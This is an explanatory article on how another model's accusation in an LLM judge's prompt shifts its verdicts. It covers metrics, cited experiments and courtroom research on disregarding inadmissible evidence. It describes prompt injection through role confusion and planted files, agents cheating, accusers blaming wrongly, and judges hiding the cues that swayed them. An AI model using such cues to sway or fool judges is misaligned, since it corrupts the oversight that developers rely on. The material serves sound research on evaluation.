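# How accusations from other models affect the verdicts of language-model judges

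## What a judge model sees, and how an accusation gets into its prompt

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that scores, compares or gives a verdict on the output or conduct of other models. Developers use them because models now produce far more work than people can grade by hand. The judge's prompt, the text it receives as input, often contains more than the work itself. It may include a third model's claim that the work is wrong or that the model that produced it cheated.

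An accusation is a statement in the judge's prompt that the assessed work is faulty or its author is at fault. The term covers only the claim, not any evidence for it. An accusation from a reliable source should influence a judge somewhat, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a failure. Contamination is the failure that occurs when an accusation changes the verdict more than its value as evidence justifies. Whether a language model can disregard an unsupported accusation, as courts ask jurors to disregard testimony they should not have heard, is an empirical question, and most of the work on it is recent.

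### What judges do

In pointwise scoring, the simplest arrangement, the judge sees one question and one answer. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model it is an expert evaluator, supplies the question and the response, and asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole number from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one. The prompt can also include a reference answer, which helps with factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also lists a listwise form, for more than two candidates at once.

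The choice between pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring depends on what the verdict is for. Pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences, where the judge's choices are used to train another model. Pointwise scoring suits tasks that need an absolute mark. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), in which judges grade students' mathematics against a reference solution, gives rubric-based grading and educational feedback as examples. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial systems in which judges also moderate content, arbitrate between agents, and decide when a draft is good enough to stop revising.

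The format affects what an accusation can do. In a comparison, a charge against one answer is a gift to the other, and a close call can tip on a small push. With a score, the same push might take half a point off and change nothing in practice, unless the mark happens to sit near a cut-off. (Kapetanovic and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 5 and accept anything from 4.0 up, so half a point matters a great deal to an answer worth 4.2.)

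Judge models now often evaluate agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with files, databases and code. The judge usually has to decide whether the agent succeeded. It reads the trajectory, the step-by-step record of what the agent did. An agentic judge also has tools, so it can open the files, run the code or query the database before it decides.

### One text, whatever the labels

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge as a function that takes the material under assessment and the evaluation context, joined end to end, and returns a score, label, ranking or rationale. The model therefore receives the rubric, the answer and the accusation as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes, rather than through separate channels.

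Developers use role tags to divide a model's input into sections. A system section holds the operator's instructions, a user section holds requests, an assistant section holds the model's own earlier output, and a tool section holds outside material, such as a web page or a file. System text outranks user text, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as instructions. But the tags are themselves part of the text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a passage, and found that the passage's style affected this representation more than its tag did. Text that sounds like a trusted role gains much of that role's authority, wherever it came from.

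So a tag separates the parts of a prompt only weakly, but it does have some effect. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how much placement matters. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an agentic judge, 138 trajectories of agents that had failed, and had it mark which errors from a fixed list each one showed. Then they added a claim that a domain expert had already found every error on the list, and measured what share of the previously unmarked errors the judge now marked. It marked 77% of them when the claim was in the system prompt, 66% when it was in a user message after the trajectory, and 43% when it was in an assistant turn at the end of the trajectory. Repeating the claim across twenty-five assistant turns had no more effect than placing it in one (42%). This evidence comes from a single judge, but it suggests that putting another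 model's accusation in a less authoritative role makes its effect smaller, though still large.

### How the accusation arrives

An accusation can reach a judge without anyone planning it. Brown and colleagues observe that deployed judges rarely receive the task alone; the prompt may already include a reviewer's note, a label from a cheaper first screening, or a rubric that anticipates a particular failure. They don't report how often this happens, but the designs of actual systems show how accusations can get into the prompt.

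To save money, some systems have a small model screen everything and a stronger one recheck part of it with the small model's label in view. Kapetanovic and colleagues studied an industry system of this kind that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. Meta's small model Llama-3-8B had sorted 441 samples into compliant, drifting and prohibited, and got only about half of them right. The researchers gave the 222 samples it had mislabeled to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which corrected 21.6% of them when the prompt left out the old label and 11.3% when it included it. This is unusually close to the situation of interest, since another model really had produced the wrong labels. However, it isn't a clean test, because the prompt with the label also gained a line giving the attempt number, and the published rates don't separate labels that wrongly accused a message from labels that wrongly cleared one.

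Some set-ups deliberately show the judge a critic's review. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the short version, the judge reads the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the full debate, it also reads further speeches from both sides, including the accused model's reply to any accusation. The critic may spot a flaw the judge would miss, so a judge that ignored every accusation would defeat the purpose of the set-up. According to the paper, the critic's review helps when the judge treats it as a claim to verify, but not when the judge merely summarizes it as testimony.

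An objection can also come after the verdict. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) models a judge that has already chosen between two answers and then reconsiders the same pair after further conversation, so only the text around the answers has changed.

Accusations can also reach a judge less deliberately, through shared logs. When several agents work on a task together, their messages, including complaints about one another, go into a common record. If the task fails, a developer may give that record to a judge and ask which agent was responsible. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The judge can receive the entire log at once and name the agent at fault and the earliest decisive step, or it can receive the log piece by piece and rule on each action in turn. If it receives the entire log, a teammate's complaint from step 40 is already in the prompt when it considers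 step 5. The fault-finding prompt in *VerifyMAS* (2026) guards against a similar problem by forbidding the judge to list agents merely because the log mentions them near the error.

How often models write such complaints seems to depend heavily on the model. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in teams with a peer that cheated. Without any mention of an auditor, Claude Opus reported the cheating in 90.0% of its final reports and Claude Sonnet in 86.7%, while the other models never went above 20%. Those accusations were true. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents in a chain reported which link they blamed for a defect, for an auditor model further on to use. When the defect was an omitted document, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first link in 95% of episodes, almost regardless of where the omission had happened. Its accusations carried 0.046 bits of information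 out of roughly 2.3 available, compared with 0.715 for Claude's. An auditor learns almost nothing when GPT-4.1 Mini blames link 1, though the accusation reads the same as one from a better-informed accuser.

Even a report that accuses no one can affect the models that read it. In the chess experiment of *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), an overseer gave a team of agents a table with each member's probability of being an imposter. Some agents that received a table of zeros treated it as a hint that the team had missed the best move, or as an endorsement of the majority. These agents were teammates voting on moves, so the result applies to judges only by analogy.

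An agentic judge can also find an accusation while investigating, since its tools return whatever the workspace contains. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists places where a false accusation can appear: a direct message, a planted file, standing project instructions, a misleading environment, or a fabricated history of the agent's own actions. The paper studies how the accused agent responds, not how a judge of its work would. But a judge with access to the same folder would read the same planted file.

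The last route is through earlier verdicts on other items, which can influence the judge without strictly accusing the item at hand. To save tokens, developers often run many items through one conversation, so the judge's previous answers stay in its prompt. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, compared twelve models' verdicts in a fresh conversation with their verdicts after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and negative histories had about one and a half times the effect of positive ones. Five earlier turns had the same effect as fifty. Earlier verdicts also enter the prompt when a system retrieves old cases as guidance. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) finds that the recorded outcomes of those cases and their facts push the new decision in opposite directions.

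### An invented example

Suppose that model A has the job of making a data-compression program faster. It edits the code, runs a timing test, and reports that the program now takes 4.1 seconds where it used to take 9.8. Model B reviews the work and writes a note. Model C, the judge, receives the task, A's report and B's note, and must decide whether A did what it was asked. The case is invented, but each part of it has a counterpart in the systems above. B's note might read in any of these ways:

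- "Model A falsified the timing result."
- "Model A falsified the timing result. Line 12 of the log shows 9.6 seconds, and the report claims 4.1."
- "Mark model A's work as failed."

C learns from the bare accusation only that B wrote it, so its value as evidence depends on B's record. The note is modest evidence if B writes such notes mostly about falsified results. But C should ignore it if B writes them about nearly everything, as GPT-4.1 Mini did with the first link of the chain.

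The note about line 12 is different because C can check it if the log is in the prompt or C has a tool to open it. The check might clear A, for example if line 12 records the run before the change. If C has no access to the log, the line number makes the accusation more detailed but no easier to test, and a judge can easily mistake that detail for support.

"Mark model A's work as failed" is an order from B, not a claim about A, so C should check only whether B has the authority to give it.

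Brown and colleagues' experiment with the list of errors comes close to testing a bare accusation. When a note stated that the trajectory contained the errors, Sonnet 4.6 filled between 46% and 65% of its blank boxes, depending on the grammar of the sentence. When the note flagged the same errors but told the judge to verify them, it filled 22–24%. Sonnet 4.6 filled 80% of the blanks when the researchers credited the claim to a domain expert, and 38% when they credited it to an earlier LLM judge, the lowest rate among the five sources they tried.

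The 38% result is this experiment's closest test of an accusation identified to the judge as another model's, but the researchers wrote the accusation themselves. They also changed the verb along with the source (the expert had "pre-tagged" the errors, while the LLM judge had "previously identified" them), so the gap between 80% and 38% may not be entirely due to the source. All the trajectories were failures, and there was no answer key for the individual errors, so some of the newly marked boxes may have been right. The result therefore shows that the verdict changed, but not that the accusation contaminated it.

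Contamination is easy to confuse with three other problems. Prompt injection is text from a low-ranking source that takes on the authority to give the model orders, like B's instruction to fail the work, whereas an accusation can contaminate a verdict without containing an instruction. In most writing on machine learning, "contamination" means that test questions have leaked into a model's training data, so the fault is in what the model learned rather than in its prompt. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) also call preference leakage a contamination problem. It is a judge's bias towards models trained on data from a generator related to the judge (the same model, one that inherits from the other, or a member of the same family), and it needs no accusation in the prompt.

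## How the effect on a verdict is measured

Researchers measure the effect of an accusation by having a judge assess the same item with and without the accusation in its prompt, changing nothing else. The accusation is the cue, and the judgement made without it is the uncued run. Suppose model C passes A's compression program when it reads only the task and A's report, but fails it when the prompt also includes B's note. The note is the most obvious explanation, but C might have given a different verdict on a second reading anyway, or reacted to the mere mention of a reviewer. Most of the experimental design is meant to rule out these other explanations.

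The comparison shows that a verdict moved, but determining whether it moved towards the truth requires a correct answer that doesn't come from the judge. Brown and colleagues used tasks with automatic checkers, such as hidden tests for a coding task, which establish whether the agent succeeded. For qualities that have no such checker, like the soundness of an agent's reasoning, they counted a flip when the judge's score moved at least 10 points on a 100-point scale from its own uncued average. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of judges that look for bias in garbled text, also uses each judge's own earlier decision as the baseline. It claims only to measure how stable the decisions are, which doesn't establish whether they are correct.

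### Separating the cue from chance

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers fifty times each. His re-run flip rate is the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict:

re-run flip rate = 1 − (runs giving the most common verdict ÷ all runs)

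The rate averaged 13.6%, but it was zero for around three in ten questions and 56% for one. A rate above 50% is possible because a tie counts as a third outcome. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so verdicts on less evenly matched work should be steadier. Yagubyan also shuffled the answers' order between runs, so some of the variation is sensitivity to order.

Researchers can reduce the randomness by setting the model's temperature, which controls it, to zero, but this may not eliminate it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports ten re-runs of four judges at temperature zero, with flip rates from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A five-point effect could therefore be noise in the Sonnet judge, though it would be striking in the Haiku judge.

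The usual remedy for inconsistent verdicts is to repeat each judgement and take the majority. Brown and colleagues ran every item three times without the cue and three times with it. If a judge gives its less common verdict 13.6% of the time, a majority of three runs will still land on that verdict about 5% of the time. If the split is 60 to 40, this happens about 35% of the time. Yagubyan needed 11 runs, on average, for the majority to match the fifty-run verdict with 95% probability. Chance reversals matter particularly in Brown and colleagues' design because the cue always contradicts the judge's majority verdict without the cue, so any reversal looks like agreement with the cue. A second batch of runs without the cue would show how many verdicts reverse by chance.

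Repeating runs doesn't make up for having few items. Kapetanovic and colleagues called their judges 192,000 times but on only 20 texts, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling the texts rather than the calls. More calls would have made the results for those 20 texts more precise, but wouldn't have made it clearer whether they apply to other texts.

(Some apparent effects are just bugs. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the program that read the judge's verdicts searched for the word CORRECT first. INCORRECT contains CORRECT, so the first run recorded 190 correct answers, 10 retractions and no errors at all. The researchers caught it because a model that small could not plausibly have been right every time.)

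### Notes that accuse no one

An accusation also makes the prompt longer and shows that somebody has looked at the work. To separate these effects from that of the charge itself, an experimenter can test a neutral note of the same length, as a placebo, and a note that names a source but asserts nothing. For A's report, the second note might be "Model B has reviewed this report." If that sentence lowers C's scores as much as "Model B found that this report is false", the charge itself adds no effect. In Brown and colleagues' experiment with the list of errors, a note that named a source and asserted nothing had about the same effect as the placebo, so the large shifts there came from the assertion.

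Kapetanovic and colleagues lacked this control. Their prompt with a low earlier score, like the one with an old label, also included an attempt number. They can subtract the effect of calling the work a revision, because another version of the prompt added only that. But they acknowledge that isolating the effect of the score would require a matching block with an irrelevant number in it.

When a judge compares two answers, experimenters can move the label instead. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) includes a condition in which both summaries came from a language model but one was labeled as the work of an older machine-learning method, and another in which the labels were reversed. Experimenters could test an accusation the same way, by attaching B's charge to one answer, then to the other, to see whether the judge's preference changes.

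It also helps to test both severity cues, which assert failure or guilt, and leniency cues, which assert success or innocence. A judge that defers to cues will follow either kind, but one that grows stricter whenever its prompt gets more complicated will fail more work under both. A researcher who tested only accusations would mistake that strictness for belief in the accuser.

### The measures, on a hundred invented reports

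Suppose C judges 100 reports, of which 60 are sound and 40 faulty. Without any note, it passes 50 of the sound reports and 10 of the faulty ones, so 80 of its verdicts are right. The experimenter then adds an accusation from B to every prompt. Of the reports it had passed, C now fails 6 of the 50 sound ones and 6 of the 10 faulty ones. No verdict changes from fail to pass. C's average score drops from 6.4 to 5.9 out of 10, and its written reasons mention the accusation in 20 cases.

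| Measure | Formula | Invented set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score shift | mean score with the cue − mean score without it | 5.9 − 6.4 = −0.5 |
| Change in acceptance rate | share passed with the cue − share passed without it | 48% − 60% = −12 points |
| Harmful flip rate | correct uncued verdicts that become wrong ÷ all correct uncued verdicts | 6 ÷ 80 = 7.5% |
| Helpful flip rate | wrong uncued verdicts that become correct ÷ all wrong uncued verdicts | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% |
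| Acknowledgement rate | cued verdicts whose stated reasons mention the cue ÷ all cued verdicts | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |

C's accuracy is 80% both before and after the accusation, even though B's note changed twelve verdicts and led C to condemn six sound reports. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show the note's effect. The change in accuracy is the number of helpful flips minus the number of harmful ones, divided by the number of items, so equal numbers cancel. The flips nearly cancelled in Brown and colleagues' pre-screening experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 78 harmful flips and 81 helpful ones, and its accuracy went from 74.7% to 75.1%.

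The two flip rates can't be compared directly, because they have different denominators. C had 80 correct verdicts and 20 wrong ones, so a harmful rate of 7.5% and a helpful rate of 30% both amount to six verdicts. The harmful rate also depends on which verdicts are counted. Thirty of C's 80 correct verdicts were already fails, so an accusation couldn't turn them into fails. If we count only the 50 correct passes, the harmful rate is 12%. Brown and colleagues use that narrower denominator when they compare severity cues with leniency cues. Their overall rate doesn't need it, because each item gets a cue that contradicts its uncued verdict.

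The significance test involves a similar choice. Since the same items appear with and without the cue, the standard method is McNemar's test, which ignores items whose result stayed the same and checks whether the changes split evenly between the two directions. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* uses an exact version of it. In the invented set, sorting the changes into right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right gives a 6 to 6 split, so the test shows no significant effect. Sorting them into pass-to-fail and fail-to-pass gives a 12 to 0 split, and a split that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 2,000 tries. The accusation made C harsher but no less accurate, so the effect shows up only with the second sorting. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* takes the second approach, testing whether garbled text creates findings of bias more often than it erases them.

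Similar drops in score can also produce different drops in acceptance rate. In the prior-score experiment of Kapetanovic and colleagues, scores from two small models fell by nearly the same amount, 0.25 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B. Acceptance fell by 3 percentage points for Llama and 9 for Qwen, because it depends on how many scores cross the 4.0 threshold.

The acknowledgement rate comes from *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), which attached made-up labels such as "expert" or "old" to pairs of answers and found that most judges almost never mentioned the labels that had swayed them. The paper also defines a verdict shift rate as the share of judgements that change when the two labels are swapped. For age labels, however, it reports the difference in how often the judge picked the first answer under each arrangement. The two quantities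 agree only if every change goes in the same direction, because opposite changes cancel out in the difference, as they do in accuracy.

The acknowledgement rate can be misleading because it counts any mention of the cue, including both "B's claim is unsupported and I have disregarded it" and "I defer to B." Computing the rate separately for the verdicts that changed is also useful. If only 3 of C's 12 changed verdicts mentioned B, someone reading C's reasons would miss three quarters of the accusation's effect.

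### When a shift is an error

A flip counts as harmful when it ends at the wrong answer, but a judge can reach a wrong answer by following credible evidence, or a right one by accepting a baseless claim that happens to be true. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that we should assess a change of answer by the support available to the model at the time. Their paper is about models that defer to a user's mistaken belief, but the argument also applies to accusations with little change.

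Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the shift that an accusation supports:

P(fault | accusation) = P(accusation | fault) × P(fault) ÷ [P(accusation | fault) × P(fault) + P(accusation | sound) × P(sound)]

Here P(fault) is the prior, the probability of fault before the accusation arrives, and the vertical bar means "given". If the prior is 0.20, and B flags 90% of faulty reports and 30% of sound ones, the probability that a flagged report is faulty is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. Out of 100 reports, B flags 18 of the 20 faulty ones and 24 of the 80 sound ones, so 18 of the 42 flagged reports are faulty.

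How much a flag from B should change the probability depends on the ratio of the two flagging rates, which is 3 to 1 here. If B also flags 90% of sound work, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.20, however confident B sounds. GPT-4.1 Mini comes close to this case, because it tended to blame the first link of the chain regardless of where the omission had happened.

Even the useful accuser has raised the probability only to 0.43. If C fails a report only when the report is more likely faulty than not, C should still pass this one, and a flip would be contamination. But if C had started at 0.40, the same accusation would raise the probability to 0.67, and C should change its verdict. So a judge that handles accusations perfectly will still flip sometimes, mostly on close cases. Contamination can also occur without a flip. If B's accusation moves C from 0.02 to 0.40, C still passes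 the report, even though Bayes' rule supports a rise only to 0.06.

The calculation changes if B has seen only what C has already checked. Suppose B flags a report exactly when the timing log disagrees with it, which happens in 90% of faulty cases and 30% of sound ones. C opens the log, finds the disagreement, and correctly raises its probability that the report is faulty from 0.20 to 0.43. C can now predict that B will accuse, so the accusation adds no information. If C still treats it as fresh evidence with the same 3-to-1 ratio, C moves to 0.69 because it has counted the log twice. Real accusers are less mechanical, and B might have noticed a line that C misread, so such an accusation can add a little information. It is best used as a reason to check the log again.

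In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of calculation into a test that needs no correct answers. They asked a model for its prior probability of an outcome, the probability of some piece of evidence if the outcome were true and if it were false, and its final estimate. Bayes' rule gives the estimate implied by the model's other answers, and the difference between this and its final estimate is its error. They also repeated the question with an opinion attributed either to a named third party or to the user, and measured the resulting shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability to the probability of its opposite, so that a move from 1% to 5% wouldn't look trivial.

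The third-party condition resembles an accusation. GPT-4o-mini moved 0.32 towards an opinion attributed to a third party, and only another 0.08 when the opinion was attributed to the user. Llama 3.2 3B showed nearly all of its shift only when the opinion was attributed to the user. Without the third-party condition, both shifts would have looked like deference to the user.

Atwell and colleagues' method is less suited to accusations because they compute the ideal estimate from the evidence alone and leave it unchanged when the opinion appears, in effect treating the opinion as uninformative. To test an accusation fairly, one would treat the accusation as the evidence and ask the judge how likely B would be to accuse if the work were faulty and if it were sound. Even then, the test would show only that the judge is consistent with its own estimates, so a judge with far too high an opinion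 of B would pass.

### Ignoring an accusation or giving it its proper weight

A judge can be held to two standards. Under the first, its verdict should be the same with or without the accusation. Under the second, its verdict should change exactly as much as the accusation's value as evidence justifies, which may be a lot. Contamination, as defined earlier, is a violation of the second standard.

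The first standard makes sense when someone wants an independent opinion, for example to combine C's verdict with B's later without counting B's twice. It is also much easier to test, because the test doesn't require a correct answer. The mean score shift, the change in acceptance rate and the number of changed verdicts can all be used, and each should be no larger than the judge's random variation.

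The best measure for the second standard is the distance between the judge's stated probability and the one that Bayes' rule gives. Harmful and helpful flip rates are only a rough substitute, and only when used together, because the harmful rate includes reasonable responses to misleading evidence and the helpful rate includes lucky deference. The right weight to give an accusation is also usually unknown. Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as a reference point and leave open how much weight a model should give to intermediate signals such as a claim of expertise.

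Many experimenters avoid the difficulty by using accusations with no evidential value, for which the right shift is zero under either standard. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their earlier scores at random. Brown and colleagues chose each cue to contradict the verdict the judge had given without one, so the cue carried no information beyond that verdict. But the judges didn't know this. Kapetanovic's judges saw what looked like a real earlier score, and Brown's read that a domain expert had reviewed the work with confidence. A judge that believed either cue had some reason to change its verdict. These experiments therefore measure failure to ignore a cue more reliably than they measure contamination. The case for contamination is strongest where the judge had already checked the facts itself and the cue gave no evidence against them.

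A better test of whether a judge gives an accusation proper weight is to vary the accuser's reliability and see whether the judge's response changes with it. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) does something similar with Werewolf, a party game in which hidden "wolves" try to mislead the villagers. After a direct accusation, models' suspicion of the accused rose by 0.98 on the study's scale when the accuser was a villager and by 0.74 when it was a wolf. The accusers are at least players in the same exchange. But the models couldn't see who was a wolf, so becoming more suspicious after a wolf's accusation isn't necessarily an error.

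Shapira and colleagues told models that a source had been right on a given percentage of earlier questions, and the models followed its wrong answers more often as the percentage rose. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, and the sources were users, experts, textbooks and tools, so this is evidence about claims in a prompt generally, not about one model accusing another. The study also tested true claims. A low adoption rate does not by itself show that a model is a better judge, because the model may also be rejecting correct answers. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%, and half of those suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong.

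## What courtroom experiments show about disregarding accusations

Courts have long asked jurors to disregard damaging information when reaching a verdict, as a developer might ask an LLM judge to do. When jurors hear something that the rules of evidence exclude, the trial judge usually tells them to disregard it. If the rules allow the evidence for one purpose only, the judge gives a limiting instruction, which tells jurors what they may and may not infer from it. Psychologists test these instructions on mock jurors, volunteers who read, hear or watch an invented trial and then give a verdict.

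These experiments are relevant to model judges because they test whether an instruction can undo the effect of something the decision-maker has already learned. They mostly use evidence, such as a recorded phone call or an earlier conviction, and none of them uses an accusation by a model.

### Mock jurors and sitting judges

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and an instruction to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. When one side objected and the judge admitted the evidence anyway, the objection seems to have strengthened the evidence's effect by drawing attention to it.

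Many courts assume that judges are better at this than jurors. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, gave trial judges seven scenarios resembling decisions they make at work. The judges had difficulty disregarding:

- demands that a party had disclosed in a settlement conference
- a conversation between a lawyer and a client, which the law keeps private
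- the sexual history of an alleged rape victim
- a plaintiff's criminal convictions
- information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing

These judges understood the rules, but inadmissible information still affected their decisions, even when they had been reminded that it was inadmissible or had ruled it inadmissible themselves. They did ignore information obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer. They also judged whether the police had good enough grounds for a search without being influenced by what the search found. Wistrich and colleagues point out that both of these scenarios directly involved constitutional rights. That may explain why the judges succeeded in them, but two scenarios are too few to establish it.

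These experiments test whether people can ignore forbidden information, not whether they give it its proper weight. Wistrich and colleagues explain that the law excludes some evidence because it tends to mislead, and other evidence for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as protecting conversations between lawyers and clients. Such a conversation may be excellent evidence, so a judge or juror who uses forbidden information hasn't necessarily got the facts wrong.

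### Why an instruction can backfire

One reason, according to Wistrich and colleagues, is that jurors may not want to comply. A juror who thinks the evidence is sound may see the instruction to disregard it as interference and give it more attention. Psychologists call this reactance. In one experiment, people who had supported a position largely turned against it when told they had "no choice" but to agree.

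Jurors who try to disregard an accusation can still fail, because to check that they aren't thinking about it, they have to keep it in mind. When researchers asked students not to think of a white bear, the students reported thinking of one more than once a minute. They also thought of it more often afterwards, when they no longer had to suppress it.

The evidence may also have changed how a juror understood the rest of the trial. Suppose a juror hears about a confession early on and therefore takes the defendant's nervousness as a sign of guilt. Setting the confession aside later doesn't automatically undo that interpretation. Wistrich and colleagues call this mental contamination, and it can happen without the juror noticing.

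An instruction to disregard evidence can also make jurors overcorrect. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence?* (Cope, 1988) describes jurors who tried so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they began to favor the defendant.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Reactance depends on a wish to protect one's freedom of choice, which we need not assume models have. An instruction to disregard an accusation could still backfire for a simpler reason, because quoting the accusation in the instruction puts it in the prompt twice. Mental contamination has a more obvious counterpart in models. If model C reads B's note and then reasons in writing about A's timing log, a later instruction to ignore the note cannot change the reasoning already in C's context.

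### Sklansky's reply

Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, argues that lawyers and psychologists have become too pessimistic about instructions to disregard evidence. He thinks the instructions probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than in others. He accepts that people can't forget on command, but he argues that jurors only have to avoid relying on the evidence, and that law in general depends on the assumption that people can base a decision on some facts and leave out others.

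Sklansky found 33 published experiments on whether mock jurors follow instructions to disregard evidence. The instructions worked in some experiments, failed in others, and backfired in a few. The reason for excluding the evidence sometimes made a difference. When Kassin and Sommers told mock jurors in 1997 that a wiretap was unreliable, the jurors disregarded it. They did so less consistently when told that the police had obtained it illegally. This fits the distinction between misleading evidence and evidence excluded on policy grounds, since a juror who wants the right answer has a reason to ignore an unreliable recording.

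Some of the failures came from poor instructions. In a 1977 experiment that is a standard example of backfiring, mock jurors ignored a police officer's testimony after the judge ruled it inadmissible, but only if the judge didn't also admonish them to disregard it. The judge excluded the testimony because the officer's stakeout "did not legally extend" to what he had seen the defendant do. Sklansky calls this objection bizarre, and jurors understandably didn't take it seriously.

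His most useful criticism concerns control groups. Some experiments compare jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who heard neither. That comparison shows whether the instruction works perfectly, but to find out whether it works at all, researchers also need a group that hears the evidence without the instruction. Suppose that 40% of jurors convict without the evidence, 60% convict with it, and 48% convict with both the evidence and the instruction. The share of the effect that the instruction removes is:

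share removed = (rate with evidence − rate with evidence and instruction) ÷ (rate with evidence − rate without evidence)

In this invented case, the share is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. A researcher who had only the 40% and 48% groups would correctly report that the instruction had not removed all of the bias, but would miss that it had removed more than half. A share above 100% would mean that the jurors had overcorrected, as Cope describes. The same calculation would work for an LLM judge, using the rate at which it fails sound work instead of the conviction rate.

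Most of the experiments also left out deliberation, although it seems to help jurors follow instructions. In a 1994 study that Sklansky cites, an instruction changed the verdicts of jurors who deliberated but not their private beliefs about guilt. An experiment that measures only jurors' beliefs could therefore miss an effect on their verdicts.

Steblay and colleagues found that instructions don't eliminate the effect, which is compatible with Sklansky's view that they reduce it. Later experiments also point to a partial effect. In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) gave 1,432 American participants a deliberately ambiguous case of theft, which in some versions also involved arson. Unexpectedly, an earlier conviction never made a guilty verdict significantly more likely, despite several attempts to find the effect, but an unauthorized wiretap had a strong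 effect.

Engel and colleagues tried a plain instruction to ignore the evidence, an instruction that admitted how hard this is, and an explanation of why a fair trial requires it. They also offered some participants a cash bonus for giving the same verdict as most people who had never heard the evidence. These measures reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A real court could not offer such a bonus, but the bonus rewards something close to what a developer wants from an LLM judge, which is the verdict it would have given without the accusation.

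Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) had more success with a package of four measures in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* The measures were to make jurors suspicious of why the evidence had come up, give them a substantive reason to disregard it, have them commit to doing so, and ask them to advise future jurors. The second experiment had all the groups that Sklansky's criticism calls for, plus one that received both the package and the judge's instruction. Jurors who received the package convicted significantly less often than the comparison groups. This is an improvement only if their conviction rate did not fall below that of jurors who never heard the evidence, because a lower rate would be overcorrection.

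### A co-defendant's confession

The closest legal parallel to one model accusing another is *Bruton v. United States*, a 1968 US Supreme Court case. Suppose two people are on trial together and one has told the police, "X and I robbed the bank." A police officer reads this confession to the jury. It is proper evidence against the person who confessed, but it also accuses X. If the confessor uses the constitutional right not to testify, X's lawyer can't question them.

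The trial judge could tell the jury to use the confession only against the person who made it, but the Supreme Court held that this instruction was not an adequate substitute for X's right to confront the accuser. The ruling was a rare exception to the courts' usual presumption that jurors follow such instructions. Four years earlier, in *Jackson v. Denno*, the Court had also refused to trust juries to ignore a confession that a judge later ruled inadmissible.

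The same problem can arise when C has to assess both A and B from the record of a joint task. Suppose B writes in its final report, "Model A and I falsified the timing result." C needs this sentence to judge B, but for A it is an accusation from a partner who may be trying to share the blame. A limiting instruction would require C to use the sentence only in judging B. *Bruton* is a reason to doubt that such an instruction would be enough, but it isn't experimental evidence, and the Court was protecting a right to cross-examine as well as judging what jurors can do.

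After *Bruton*, prosecutors who had a confession of this kind could ask for separate trials, do without the confession, or edit it. For a judge model, the counterpart of separate trials is a separate call for each agent. The law review comment *You Should See “The Other Person”* explains that editing proved harder to regulate. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), the Court allowed a confession edited to remove every sign that the other defendant existed, even though other evidence could still connect that defendant to the confession. In *Gray v. Maryland* (1998), it rejected obvious edits such as a blank space or the word "deleted", because jurors would fill in the name.

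*Samia v. United States* (2023) narrowed the protection. The Court allowed a confession in which "the other person" replaced the defendant's name, as long as the jury also received a limiting instruction. It considered only the wording of the confession, not whether the rest of the trial made clear who the other person was. The comment argues that the decision threatens to dismantle the protection, and Justice Kagan warned in dissent that prosecutors could now always get around *Bruton*.

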